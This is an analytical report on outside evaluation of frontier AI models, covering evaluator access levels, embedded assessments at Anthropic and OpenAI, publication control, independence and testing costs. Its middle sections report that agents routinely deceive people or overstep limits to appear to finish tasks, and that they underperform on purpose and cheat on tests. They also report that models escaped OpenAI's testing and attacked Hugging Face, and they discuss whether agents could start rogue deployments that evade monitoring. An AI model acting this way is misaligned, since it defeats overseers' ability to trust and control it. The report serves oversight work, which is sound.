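Z.AI, the Chinese company behind the GLM models, released the open model GLM-5.3 in stages. Tse and colleagues, some of whom work there, report that vetted security partners first tested the model in controlled settings. The company then gave wider access through an API, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. Until then, it could still have decided not to publish them. Casper and colleagues found no mention of staged deployment as a safety measure in the documentation of 16 prominent open models, so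 the practice may be rare or seldom reported.

Releasing a model in stages reduces the harm from a flaw that appears early. If the first stage reaches 1 per cent of customers and they suffer 1 per cent of the daily harm, a flaw that takes 25 days to find and correct does as much harm as it would in a quarter of a day at full release. But a smaller group produces less evidence. With 100 million uses a day at full release, 20 days of monitoring cover 2 billion uses. One per cent of customers would need 2,000 days to produce as many. The developer can partly make up for this by checking a larger share of the records, but that will not reveal failures that have not yet happened.

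The 30-day trial would produce 30 million uses. If the developer saw no failures and would have noticed any that occurred, the 3/n rule puts the failure rate below about 1 in 10 million, with 95 per cent confidence. At full release, that still allows up to 10 failures a day. The bound holds only if later customers use the model as the first ones did. A developer that begins with trusted partners learns little about how criminals would use the model, because it has deliberately kept them out. The developer also has to look for the right problem, which OpenAI failed to do in its small trial of the sycophantic GPT-4o update.

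A trial of this kind cannot limit a loss that a single user could cause, such as the release of a dangerous pathogen, or show what a scaffold written next year will add to the model's abilities. If the weights are open, people will also fine-tune the model in ways that an ordinary trial would not reveal. Casper and colleagues suggest that a developer could first offer fine-tuning through its own service, with few restrictions, to see what people try. The developer could still close the service if the results were alarming.

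## Access for outside evaluators

Anyone outside the company who wants to know in September whether the coding model is still safe depends on the developer for most of the evidence. An outside evaluator can open an account and test the model as a customer, but filters may hide some of what the model can do, and only the developer and its customers have records of real use.

### What evaluators need over time

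Evaluators need a version of a model for a limited time to test it before release, but they need that version to remain available as a frozen baseline to measure change afterwards. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) call this stable access in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. Stable access also lets other people repeat a test and makes it harder for a developer to publish only its best runs.

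Evaluators also need notice of changes. If a developer tells them a month before giving its coding model a browser, they can test the model with and without it. Otherwise they may see only an unexplained rise in the score. Changes can spoil even a single round of testing before release, because a model may change so much in the last 20 business days that evaluators don't test the version that is released.

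After release, evaluators also still need a version of the model without the filters and refusals that limit ordinary users, and ideally permission to fine-tune it. *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators* explains that if evaluators with deeper access than users cannot bring out a dangerous ability, users are unlikely to manage it either. Someone who gets around the coding model's filters in August can use abilities that evaluators could not reach through an ordinary account.

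Records of a model's reasoning help evaluators interpret a low score, because they can show whether the model refused, underperformed on purpose or could not do the task. These records may not always be available. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* warns that competition may push developers towards models that no longer reason in words people can read.

Privacy makes usage data harder to share. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research* describes one attempt, a project with METR and research groups at Stanford and Oxford. Each group chose its own questions and used a privacy-preserving tool to analyse roughly 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026. Anthropic could review the results only for users' privacy, its own confidential information, accuracy, and details that might help people break its rules. These terms are much narrower than a general right of approval, although a company could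 interpret a right to check accuracy too broadly.

Some of the evidence is in documents or known only to staff. METR writes that when it reviewed Anthropic's report on sabotage risk in October 2025, it received unredacted internal material and written answers to its questions, and interviewed key employees. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, says in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that interviews are valuable because employees "tell you what you're missing".

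Government evaluators already have some continuing access. According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI*, the company's work with the two institutes began as consultations and became a partnership that let them test its systems at several stages of development.

### Three levels of access

The European Union's code of practice calls for "appropriate" access without defining it in detail. Charnock and colleagues therefore propose three levels, which combine access to the model, information about it and time to test it.

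With black-box access, evaluators can send requests to the model and read its answers, sometimes along with its reasoning. Grey-box access adds limited information about the model's internal workings, such as the probability it assigns to each possible next word. With white-box access, evaluators can read and change the model's internal activity and compute gradients, which show how small changes to its weights would affect an answer.

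| | AL1 | AL2 adds | AL3 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Black-box access, checkpoints, a version without refusals, raw reasoning, filters that evaluators can switch off | Fine-tuning on the evaluators' own data, control over how the model picks words, word probabilities, the filters' responses | Full view of internal activity and gradients, direct access to the filters, fine-tuning towards any goal the evaluators set |
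| Information | Topics in the training data, standing instructions, tools, statements about the company's own results, how the safeguards work | Settings of the deployed system, a detailed description of the company's test methods | Contents of the training data, design of the scaffold, full internal reports and transcripts, rules for staff access |
| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
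| Suggested use | Minor updates and low-risk models | Models with a large jump in capability | Models with a step change in capability, or decisions that depend on the result |

AL1 allows evaluators to find obvious weaknesses and give basic assurance. At AL2, they can use word probabilities to measure rare behaviour with much less computation, as Jones and colleagues did in their forecasts. If a prompt has a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing a particular harmful sentence, evaluators with AL2 access can calculate that chance in one pass, whereas those with black-box access would have to run the prompt 100,000 times to see the sentence about ten times. Fine-tuning at AL2 can also bring out abilities that prompts do not reach.

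White-box access (AL3) matters most if a model may be hiding something. Apollo Research (2026) argues that evaluation awareness makes this access necessary. Changing a model's internal activity can sometimes expose behaviour that no prompt reveals. The evidence comes mainly from open models. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues wrote that no outside evaluator had piloted such methods on a closed model.

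The three kinds of access depend on one another. Evaluators cannot read thousands of pages of documents in a week, and a complete description of the training data will not reveal a backdoor (a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave). But better data from each run can partly make up for a short test. A company can therefore offer different levels of each kind of access, such as grey-box access with little information about its training methods.

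One weakness of the scheme is that someone has to decide which updates are minor. The coding model's developer might have considered the browser a minor update and offered AL1, although the browser tripled the number of attacks the model completed. A developer could avoid this mistake by offering AL2 whenever it adds a tool, however minor the tool seems.

Deeper access also creates security risks. An evaluator could work out details of a model's design from its word probabilities, or carry knowledge from one company to a competitor. Someone could also steal and use a version of the model that does not refuse requests. In August, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that models had acted beyond the intended limits of tests at two outside partners, in some cases with lowered safeguards. Attackers also stole one of METR's keys to public models and later probed its infrastructure, though METR's *Updates*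 states that they probably reached no sensitive information.

Charnock and colleagues think that companies can manage these risks and that AL2 is already within reach. Evaluators can work in the company's offices or through an API, which keeps the weights on the company's servers. Companies can also give evaluators temporary accounts, limit those accounts to what each task requires, and log what evaluators do. Testing only inside the company would not remove the danger, since the models that attacked Hugging Face escaped from OpenAI's own testing.

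### METR's assessment of four companies

In early 2026, METR tried an assessment that was not tied to any release. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally between 16 February and 16 March. METR wanted to know whether such agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs on its own without human knowledge or permission.

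Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning. It also shared non-public information about the models' abilities, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast the company was progressing. METR then wrote a private report for each company. The companies decided which of their non-public information METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report.

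METR organised the evidence summarised in its *Progress Report* (2026) under means, motive and opportunity. To study means, it used six benchmarks, eight open-ended challenges and information about the companies' own use of agents. Agents could complete software projects that would take an expert days or weeks if progress was easy to check. They were much weaker at stealth, strategic judgement and anticipating an opponent.

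In assessing agents' motives, METR put little weight on staged tests of misbehaviour and relied more on real incidents, some of which companies had reported to it privately. Agents routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish hard tasks or appear to have finished them. But METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had done something egregious to gain long-term power.

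To judge opportunity, METR studied the companies' safeguards. One of its researchers spent three weeks inside Anthropic testing the software that monitors the company's agents and found several new weaknesses. METR still thought current models would find it very hard to defeat the monitoring. The models needed to reason in words to do hard tasks, so a monitor that read their reasoning had a good chance of noticing a plan to defeat it.

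METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but could not have made them robust against a determined effort to shut them down. It expected more robust deployments to become substantially more plausible within months. METR did not put a probability on its conclusion. The conclusion depended on how several companies monitored and used their agents, so a test of any one model before release could hardly have supported it.

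The companies received a draft of the public report a week before publication but had no right to approve it. METR acknowledges that they were otherwise well protected, since any company could leave without public notice any time before approving the use of its information. A company that disliked its private report could therefore have withdrawn without readers knowing it had taken part.

Companies could also remove or anonymise any non-public information about themselves. METR mentioned a removal only if it considered the material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. It avoided inviting comparisons between companies and sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. METR stands by its conclusions but says the pilot was not designed to provide robust accountability. The report is therefore better evidence about the industry as a whole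 than about whether one company is more careful than another.

METR considers periodic assessments of a company much more promising for assessing misalignment than assessments of one model at its release. It planned to repeat the process in late 2026 and lists a second exercise for August to October. In October it published proposals for studying a developer's internal incidents, its control over its agents and the effect of automation on its research.

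### A Risk Report that did not persuade METR

Evaluators can also review a company's own assessment. Anthropic's Risk Report of February 2026 had a section on the risks from automated AI research. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, from May, found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion.

Part of Anthropic's case rested on a survey about how people used its model. METR thought that the results provided little evidence about the overall risk. It objected to the sample size and to the questions' level of detail and framing. Its own earlier research had also shown that people find it difficult to answer such questions accurately. Readers therefore could not rely on the survey to show that the risk was low, although its flaws did not mean that the risk was high.

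The review came about three months after the report and covered Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models, but not Claude Mythos Preview. METR's reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August report also came two to three months later, on 20 October and 5 November. If capability doubles every four months, a review that takes this long uses up much of the time a developer has to respond. Evaluators who already work inside the company could probably start sooner.

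### Embedded evaluators at Anthropic

An embedded evaluator has standing access to a company's systems and staff. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access so that they could check the company's safety practices, report incidents and study how it trains models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had begun to receive this access.

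Reuters reported that six METR employees have office space, company computers and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic cannot veto their findings about risks, incidents or its practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, and METR can question these in public without revealing what Anthropic removed.

METR's team still has no access to Anthropic's customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. It can therefore study staff use of the models more easily than customer use. The conversation-analysis project from earlier in the year filled some of that gap, but METR would need similar projects regularly to follow changes in customer use. Secrecy about the architecture could also weaken a safety argument. In its pilot, METR used architectural information to conclude that the companies' best models could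 not do long chains of reasoning without writing them down. If a future design changed this, an evaluator without access to the architecture might have to take Anthropic's word that monitoring still worked.

Anthropic is developing three tiers of access.

| Tier | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Narrow investigations | Only with Anthropic's approval |
| 2 | More information | No approval needed, but Anthropic can require redactions, which evaluators can challenge in public |
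| 3 | Similar to an employee's | Rights similar to those in tier 2 |

METR is in tier 3. SecureBio is in tier 1 and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August Risk Report. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and broader publication rights afterwards. An evaluator in tier 1 may have found a problem that it cannot publish, so a claim that an outside evaluator found no problem is hard to interpret without knowing the evaluator's tier.

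### OpenAI's pilots

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised "employee-like access" in September. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced the first phase of the company's programme on 16 November, and by December the company had agreements with four organisations for that phase.

| Evaluator | Subject | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine their developers' controls, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months, two public reports |
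| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards | METR sets its priorities within the agreed run |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks, no public results on models that are only in internal use |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some public findings |

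These evaluators can examine things that an ordinary pre-release test misses. METR can sample checkpoints from the training run and read the records of its monitors. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI also offers access to source code, training data and discussions with researchers, depending on what each evaluation requires. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) covers training, tests and internal deployment, so evaluators may be able to trace a behaviour seen in one stage to its cause in another.

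Outside evaluators working on a defined project get much less access than employees. Von Arx told Boise State Public Radio that only two of the four groups seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read Slack, OpenAI's internal chat. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. This rule gives employees who want to report a problem discreetly good reason to stay silent.

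thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but points out that none of them will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. OpenAI acknowledges that METR's task is less extensive than the alignment assessment METR had proposed. The company replies that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees. A second METR assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring, depends on an agreement about its scope. OpenAI and Transluce intend to begin a broader project of about eight weeks in early 2027, which would include information about how test results affect release decisions.

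An earlier exercise at OpenAI shows that evaluators can find serious problems in a short, closely supervised visit. METR and Redwood Research each sent one person to test the company's internal monitoring between 21 July and 11 August. They could see internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff, but worked under escort on computers kept in the building. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the two evaluators found several new vulnerabilities. OpenAI says it has patched those that affected its production safeguards. The evaluators had not checked whether the patches work, but a repeat visit could establish this.

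### Who decides what evaluators publish

Evaluators' rights to publish varied widely in 2026, even among METR's projects. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the text, according to METR. After the monitoring exercise, OpenAI received a 61-page report and the public received a broad summary.

| Work in 2026 | Control over publication |
|---|---|
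| METR's assessment of four companies, February to March | No company approval of the final report, but each company could withdraw unannounced and remove its non-public information |
| METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol, June | OpenAI reviewed and approved the text |
| METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI, July to August | OpenAI could redact the public summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose the redactions |
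| METR at Anthropic, from October | No veto on findings, narrow redactions that METR can question in public |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI, from November | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, and Apollo can explain how they affect its conclusions |

OpenAI cannot ask Apollo to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo needs OpenAI's formal confirmation to publish anything it learns from employees, unless it can establish the point independently. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions, without disclosing the information.

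Companies have a legitimate reason for some of this control. Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over publication because they feared leaks of trade secrets. A trade secret can also be evidence of risk. For example, the amount of computing a company used for training could help competitors, but outsiders might need it to judge how fast the company's models are improving. If evaluators can disclose and dispute redactions, companies can protect their secrets while readers still learn that the public evidence is incomplete.

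METR proposed in October that developers allow private interviews with staff, publish assessments promptly and be open about redactions and limits on access. These terms would be especially useful in repeated evaluation. If one report has many redactions and the next has few, readers need to know whether the company has less to hide or the evaluator was allowed to publish more.

### Whether the evaluators are independent

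Companies currently choose their evaluators, so they can pick ones that are unlikely to write a damaging report instead of trying to influence what the report says. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI can also approve individual members of the evaluation teams in many cases. Mother Jones' parent organisation has sued OpenAI, but the published terms support much of the article's criticism.

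The usual defence of evaluators with ties to AI companies is that few people have the necessary skills, and many of those people know or have worked with company staff. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) argues that such ties would disqualify many of METR's staff if they had to meet the standards for financial auditors. METR has disclosed that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts staff from AI labs.

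A comment on the essay *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad* compares this with finance, where regulators also recruit people who know the industry. The commenter prefers to judge evaluators by their decisions, and thinks their fear of losing access is a much better criticism. METR's account of its pilot supports that view, because METR says its need for good relationships with companies affected how hard it pushed back on redactions. But in its May review, METR publicly rejected an argument by a company it depended on for access. This single review shows that dependence has not made METR's reports worthless, though it does not show how many criticisms evaluators have held back.

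Commercial ties are a separate problem. The first embedded evaluator that Anthropic announced was Accenture, whose AI arm, Faculty, is in charge of the evaluation. Anthropic pays for the work, and the two companies have had a joint business group since December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Anthropic says that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. Accenture is large enough to survive without Anthropic's business, but it could still lose sales over a harsh report, and disclosing that conflict to readers would not remove it.

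### What a small team can establish

Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs says of the METR team at Anthropic that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab" (Global Security Mag, *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*). Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to bank examiners, but Krell says large banks have whole teams of resident examiners and decades of established procedure. He expects the six people to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents.

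A simple calculation with invented numbers shows how much they could miss. Suppose that each of six people reads 50 randomly chosen records of agents' work a day for 20 days, which makes 6,000 records. If one record in 10,000 shows serious misbehaviour, the chance that they see no example is

(1 − 1/10,000)^6,000 ≈ 0.55

Outside evaluators would do much better if they started with records that the company's monitors had flagged, but they would then depend on those monitors. A small team can therefore be more useful by testing whether the monitors work and investigating specific incidents than by trying to read everything.

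AI can help with the reading, but it also introduces errors. The outside team that investigated the Hugging Face attack spent six days on site at OpenAI and had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, Mother Jones reports. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators, said that the agents' work often lacked important details, was wrong or was very hard to understand. More human staff and more time to check a sample of the agents' conclusions by hand would make such an investigation more reliable.

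Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) asks how to make sure that outside access to AI companies produces useful results. Anthropic's survey, for example, was so poorly designed that even an evaluator with access to every answer would have needed a better one to judge the risk. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, likewise says that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). But some questions cannot be answered without access to the company. For example, nobody outside OpenAI could have tested its internal monitoring from a customer account.

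Even good evidence may change nothing if nobody is required to act on it. Torchbearer Community's *Evaluating AI capabilities* attributes this objection to Gabriel Alfour, who wrote the essay on evaluation regimes. Gyges makes the related point that METR has authority at Anthropic only as long as Anthropic allows it. Publishing their findings gives evaluators some influence, because customers, journalists and governments can respond, but it does not let evaluators stop a training run or withdraw a model.

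### Researchers without an agreement

Many people test released models without an arrangement with the developer. *Facilitate Appropriate Access to AI Systems For Evaluation* (2024), from the US government agency NTIA, notes that some evaluations are possible without a company's cooperation but that independent researchers will sometimes need access. They also need some protection when they test a product they can already use.

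Companies' terms of service commonly forbid customers to bypass a model's safeguards, which evaluators must try to do in order to test them. An academic who asks a coding model to attack a mock network may look like a criminal to an automatic classifier, and the developer might suspend her account before she can repeat the result. If her work involves getting into a computer system without permission, she may also worry about a lawsuit or prosecution under anti-hacking laws.

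A safe harbour is a commitment not to punish people who do such research under stated conditions. The coding model's developer could promise not to sue or permanently ban researchers who test only their own accounts and computers, avoid other people's data and report serious findings privately before they publish. It could either register researchers beforehand, so that its staff can tell their tests from attacks, or review suspensions afterwards. Registration works faster, but it would let the developer turn away critics unless someone independent handled applications.

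A developer that promises not to sue good-faith researchers has to set specific conditions. If it decides only afterwards what counts as good faith, researchers cannot know whether their work is protected. If the promise is too broad, criminals could call themselves researchers to gain protection. A developer can waive only its own claims and cannot stop prosecutors or third parties from taking action, so full protection would require a change in the law.

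A safe harbour would not give researchers the reasoning records or unfiltered models that embedded evaluators can get. Charnock and colleagues note that usage caps can also leave people who test the commercial product with too few runs for a reliable result. Researchers who run an open model on their own computers do not face these limits.

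## Staff, computing and money

An evaluator needs staff and computing for a few weeks to test a model once before release, but needs them all year to test it every quarter.

### What evaluators pay for

Some costs come up once, some every year, and some with every test.

| Component | Mostly paid once | Paid every year | Paid at every test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building tasks | Design, writing and trial runs | Replacing tasks that have leaked or become too easy | Little |
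| Running models | Connecting the model to the test | Little | Tokens and rented chips |
| Human baselines | Timing people on each task | New baselines for replaced tasks | Nothing |
| Expert review | Writing the marking rules | Training reviewers | Reading runs, looking for cheating, interpreting scores |
| Secure facilities | Building an isolated network | Rent, guards and security checks | Staff who watch the runs |
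| Maintenance | Nothing | Repairing software that has stopped working | Adapting the test to a changed product |

An evaluation's one-time costs can far exceed the cost of a single run. RE-Bench, a set of seven AI research tasks from METR, allows eight hours for each task. Renting the chips for one pass costs $140 to $840, according to *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), an article on Hugging Face's website. But the human baseline took 71 attempts by experts. If each attempt lasted the full eight hours and an expert's time cost $200 an hour, the baseline would have cost about $114,000. METR can reuse it for as long as the tasks stay the same.

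Some tasks, however, soon have to be replaced. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios that a client wanted a harder cyber security test built on zero-days, software flaws that have not been made public. Canal said that he would have to buy them on a market where the Russian and North Korean governments also bid, and that one can cost $50,000 to $100,000. Twenty such tasks would cost $1 million to $2 million. Once the software's maker learns of a flaw and fixes it, evaluators need a new one, so the cost would recur every year or two.

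### What it costs to run a benchmark

Axios reported in July 2026 that larger tests were making some benchmarks too expensive to build. The best public accounts come from *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), a project that tests agents on web navigation, software engineering, scientific research and customer service. The project spent about $40,000 on 21,730 attempts by nine models at nine benchmarks, or a little under $2 an attempt. That average hides a very wide range. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* gives these costs for testing one agent once on a whole benchmark:

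| Benchmark | Work | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| CORE-Bench Hard | Reproducing the results of 45 papers | $2 to $510 |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | Fixing 50 software faults | $4 to $1,600 |
| GAIA | General assistant tasks | $7.80 to $2,829 |
| MLE-Bench | Entering 75 machine learning competitions | About $5,500 |
| PaperBench | Replicating 20 research papers from scratch | About $9,500 |

Many tests cost much less than the upper figures. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) puts the median cost of running one agent on eight of the leaderboard's benchmarks at roughly $800. Published costs can also be unreliable. *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* (2026) recalculated them from the number of tokens each agent used, and some differed from the leaderboard's figures by a factor of up to 11.7.

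Longer tasks cost more because an agent takes more steps, and at each step the model usually reads the record of its earlier steps again. If every step adds k tokens to the record, then over n steps the model reads

k + 2k + … + nk = k·n(n + 1)/2

If each step adds 2,000 tokens and the model rereads the whole record every time, it reads about 2.6 million tokens over 50 steps and 10.1 million over 100. Doubling the length of the task therefore almost quadruples the reading. At $15 per million tokens, the price for Claude Opus 4.1, an older Anthropic model, the cost rises from $38 to $152. Discounts for text the model has already read and scaffolds that summarise the record reduce the increase but seldom remove it.

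Reasoning models also cost more to evaluate because they generate more tokens. *Benchmarking Costs Climb* reports that OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, produced more than 44 million tokens on seven benchmarks, compared with about 5.5 million for GPT-4o. Recent models keep improving with much larger token budgets, so an evaluator who saves money by stopping runs early may underestimate what the model can do.

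Evaluators can spend a lot of money testing agents with a poor scaffold and still underestimate what agents can do. On GAIA, one agent scored 28.5 per cent at a cost of $2,828, while another scored 57.6 per cent for $1,686.

Repeating the runs multiplies all these costs. On one customer service benchmark, an agent's success rate fell from 60 per cent to 25 per cent when it had to succeed in all eight attempts rather than in a single attempt. Running each evaluation eight times would raise the leaderboard's bill from $40,000 to about $320,000. The project has paused its evaluations of new models to work on reliability.

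Sums like these are too large for many university groups but small for a company that spends tens of millions of dollars on training a model. Money cannot solve every problem that Axios describes. Evaluators often share one connection to an unreleased model, with a cap on its use. If the cap were 2 million tokens a minute and a test needed 1,000 runs of 50 million tokens each, the test would take more than 17 days of continuous running, however much the evaluator was willing to pay. Long tests are easier to run on released models because no launch date cuts them short.

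### Who has the staff

Britain's AI Security Institute has over 100 technical staff and has tested more than 30 models, according to the annual report of its parent department, DSIT (2026). Its budget is harder to establish because DSIT's main spending tables for 2026–27 do not list the institute separately. Computer Weekly reports that the institute will become part of the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet.

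Official budgets and staff numbers are even harder to find for CAISI, its American counterpart, and for the AI Office, which enforces the European Union's rules on general-purpose AI. Founders Pledge, which raises money for charities, claims that the AI Office lacks the capacity to enforce its safety standards. It was asking for donations when it said this, but the AI Office does buy outside expertise, including from METR, which has a contract to help it assess the risk of losing control of AI. Founders Pledge has granted $500,000 to the research group FAR.AI, which is building tests of manipulation for the office.

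METR's finances are better documented. In August 2026, METR announced that donors had committed around $71 million over the previous six months. It received $13.6 million in contributions in the whole of 2024, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Impala's *MODEL EVALUATION AND THREAT RESEARCH INC*, a page of tax data, shows revenue of the same size and expenses of $8.2 million. Donors may pay the $71 million over several years, so it is not an annual budget. Still, it is a large increase for METR, which said in its *november 2025 progress report* (2025) that it could use about $5 million in 2026 for each of its three main areas of work.

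METR's accounts also understate what its work would cost an evaluator that did not get free tokens from AI companies.

METR has found it easier to raise money than to hire. In Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*, METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, says it is short of talent. METR had about 35 employees at the time and was advertising salaries of up to $503,000. By October it still had fewer than 50 full-time staff, CNBC reports, and six of its people now work inside Anthropic.

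Smaller evaluators are in a weaker position. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) calls their funding brittle because many can easily become dependent on the companies they assess. Anthropic, which pays Accenture to evaluate it, has said that in the long term the money should come from pooled or government sources. Steady funding matters more when evaluations are repeated, because a company has a reason to pay for a test before launching a model, but few people will pay to test the same model again a year later.

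### A yearly budget

An evaluator can estimate the annual cost of testing as

annual cost = M × N × (T × R × c + h × w)

Here M is the number of models and N the number of tests a year. Each test has T tasks with R runs per task, each run costs c, and reviewers spend h hours at an hourly cost of w. Suppose that:

- the evaluator covers 10 models
- each test has 100 tasks with 10 runs each
- a run costs $10, about the average that AISI reported for cyber tasks with a limit of 50 million tokens
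- review takes 200 hours at $200 an hour

All of these are assumptions except the cost of a run, and that will vary with the model and the task. One test of one model then costs

100 × 10 × $10 + 200 × $200 = $10,000 + $40,000 = $50,000

Testing all 10 models once a year costs $500,000 and takes 2,000 hours of review. Testing them quarterly costs $2 million and takes 8,000 hours, which is full-time work for five people at 1,600 hours a year each.

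In this example, staff cost four times as much as computing. If longer tasks raised the cost of each run to $100, computing would cost $100,000 per test and quarterly testing would cost $5.6 million a year. The formula also leaves out tasks, baselines, facilities and maintenance. If those cost another $1 million a year under either schedule, moving from annual to quarterly tests would double the total cost, from $1.5 million to $3 million, instead of quadrupling it.

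### A cheap screen

The evaluator can save much of this by running a short test, or screen, and repeating the full evaluation only if the result has moved. Suppose that a screen has 20 tasks with 5 runs each and needs 10 hours of review. It costs $1,000 for computing and $2,000 for staff. The evaluator tests each model fully once a year and screens it in the other three quarters, and one screen in five leads to another full test. The yearly cost per model is

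$50,000 + 3 × $3,000 + 3 × 0.2 × $50,000 = $89,000

| Schedule | Cost for 10 models | Review hours |
|---|---|---|
| One full test a year | $500,000 | 2,000 |
| Four full tests a year | $2,000,000 | 8,000 |
| One full test and three screens, with follow-up | $890,000 | 3,500 |

Screening costs less than half as much as four full tests. At these prices, screening would save money unless more than 94 per cent of screens led to a full test.

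Screening saves resources but can miss a change. Suppose that a model has so far completed 10 per cent of simulated attacks, and that 13 or more successes in the screen's 100 runs trigger a full test. An unchanged model would reach 13 by chance about 20 per cent of the time, which is the basis for assuming that one screen in five leads to a full test. The screen would detect a rise in the true rate to 20 per cent 97 per cent of the time, but a rise to 15 per cent only 75 per cent of the time. The real screen would be less reliable, because five runs of the same task tend to have similar results.

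Evaluators can also save computing by choosing tasks carefully. They can make question-and-answer tests 100 to 200 times shorter and still rank models in nearly the same order. For agents, the best reported saving is a factor of 2 to 3.5, achieved by using only tasks that 30 to 70 per cent of earlier attempts solved. *EarlyEval* (2026) instead predicts the outcome of a run before it finishes, which saves steps while largely preserving success rates and rankings.

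To make a safety decision, evaluators need to know how close a model is to a fixed danger level, which a ranking does not show. A screening test of medium-difficulty tasks would also miss a model's first success at a very hard task. Evaluators need to keep the screening test's scaffold up to date and, whatever its results, run a full test after a major change.

### Old models and new ones

Time spent on old models leaves staff less time for new ones, which are usually more capable and which evaluators know less about. METR's website lists about 25 technical staff, so five people reviewing quarterly tests would be a fifth of them.

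This is a good objection to testing every old model in full every quarter. If a newer model is more capable, equally easy to get and no better protected, attackers have little reason to use the old one, and testing the newer model covers most of the danger from both. But the old model may have weaker safeguards or open weights. It may also misbehave in ways its successor does not, and customers may have given it access to systems that are not connected to the new one. Retests also need less staff time than first tests, because the tasks and baselines already exist. They can also help testers assess new models by showing how much ability earlier tests missed.

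Evaluators can set priorities by asking how much a new result could change what someone does, and how much harm that would prevent. They can consider the model's exposure, which depends on how many users it has and what it can reach, reversibility, which depends on whether the developer can withdraw the model, and how close the model is to a dangerous threshold. All the models in this table except the coding model are invented.

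| Model | Exposure | Can the developer withdraw it? | Simulated attacks completed (danger level: 8 of 20) | Plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding model with a browser | Millions of users, some with live servers | Yes | 6 | Full test every quarter and before each change |
| Prototype in internal use | 30 engineers, with access to company systems | Yes | 7 | Full test now, before more staff use it |
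| Older open model | Unknown | No | 5 | Full test when a much better scaffold appears |
| Old chatbot without tools | Millions of users | Yes | 0 | Screen twice a year |

Evaluators should usually start with the model closest to the danger threshold. The open model is an exception, because testing it again is worth the staff time mainly if somebody can use a warning to strengthen defences. Multiplying scores for the three considerations would be a mistake, because the prototype would get a low total for having so few users, even though it is closest to the threshold and one of the engineers using it could give it a great deal of access.

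### What automation can replace

Software can already run tests, mark many of the answers and search the records for signs of trouble. AISI has published a testing platform called Inspect, and METR's *Progress Report March* (2026) describes the release of Hawk, which runs evaluations at very large scale and already has at least one government user. Shared tools save each new evaluator some of the one-time cost. Evaluators could save more by sharing complete records of their runs, so that others don't pay to repeat them, but published records can leak the tasks.

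AI can also do part of the review. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) reports that an AI review of GPT-5's reasoning found many cases of cheating and helped METR judge that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose. Using an AI judge to mark one PaperBench paper costs $66 with a small OpenAI model and about $830 with a larger one.

People are still needed to notice when a test is wrong. In the original version of one airline customer service test, an agent that did nothing at all passed 38 per cent of the tasks. An automated grader would have followed its rules correctly in recording those passes. People also have to decide how to count runs in which an agent cheated. AI reviewers can pick out suspicious runs, but people should read a random sample of the rest.

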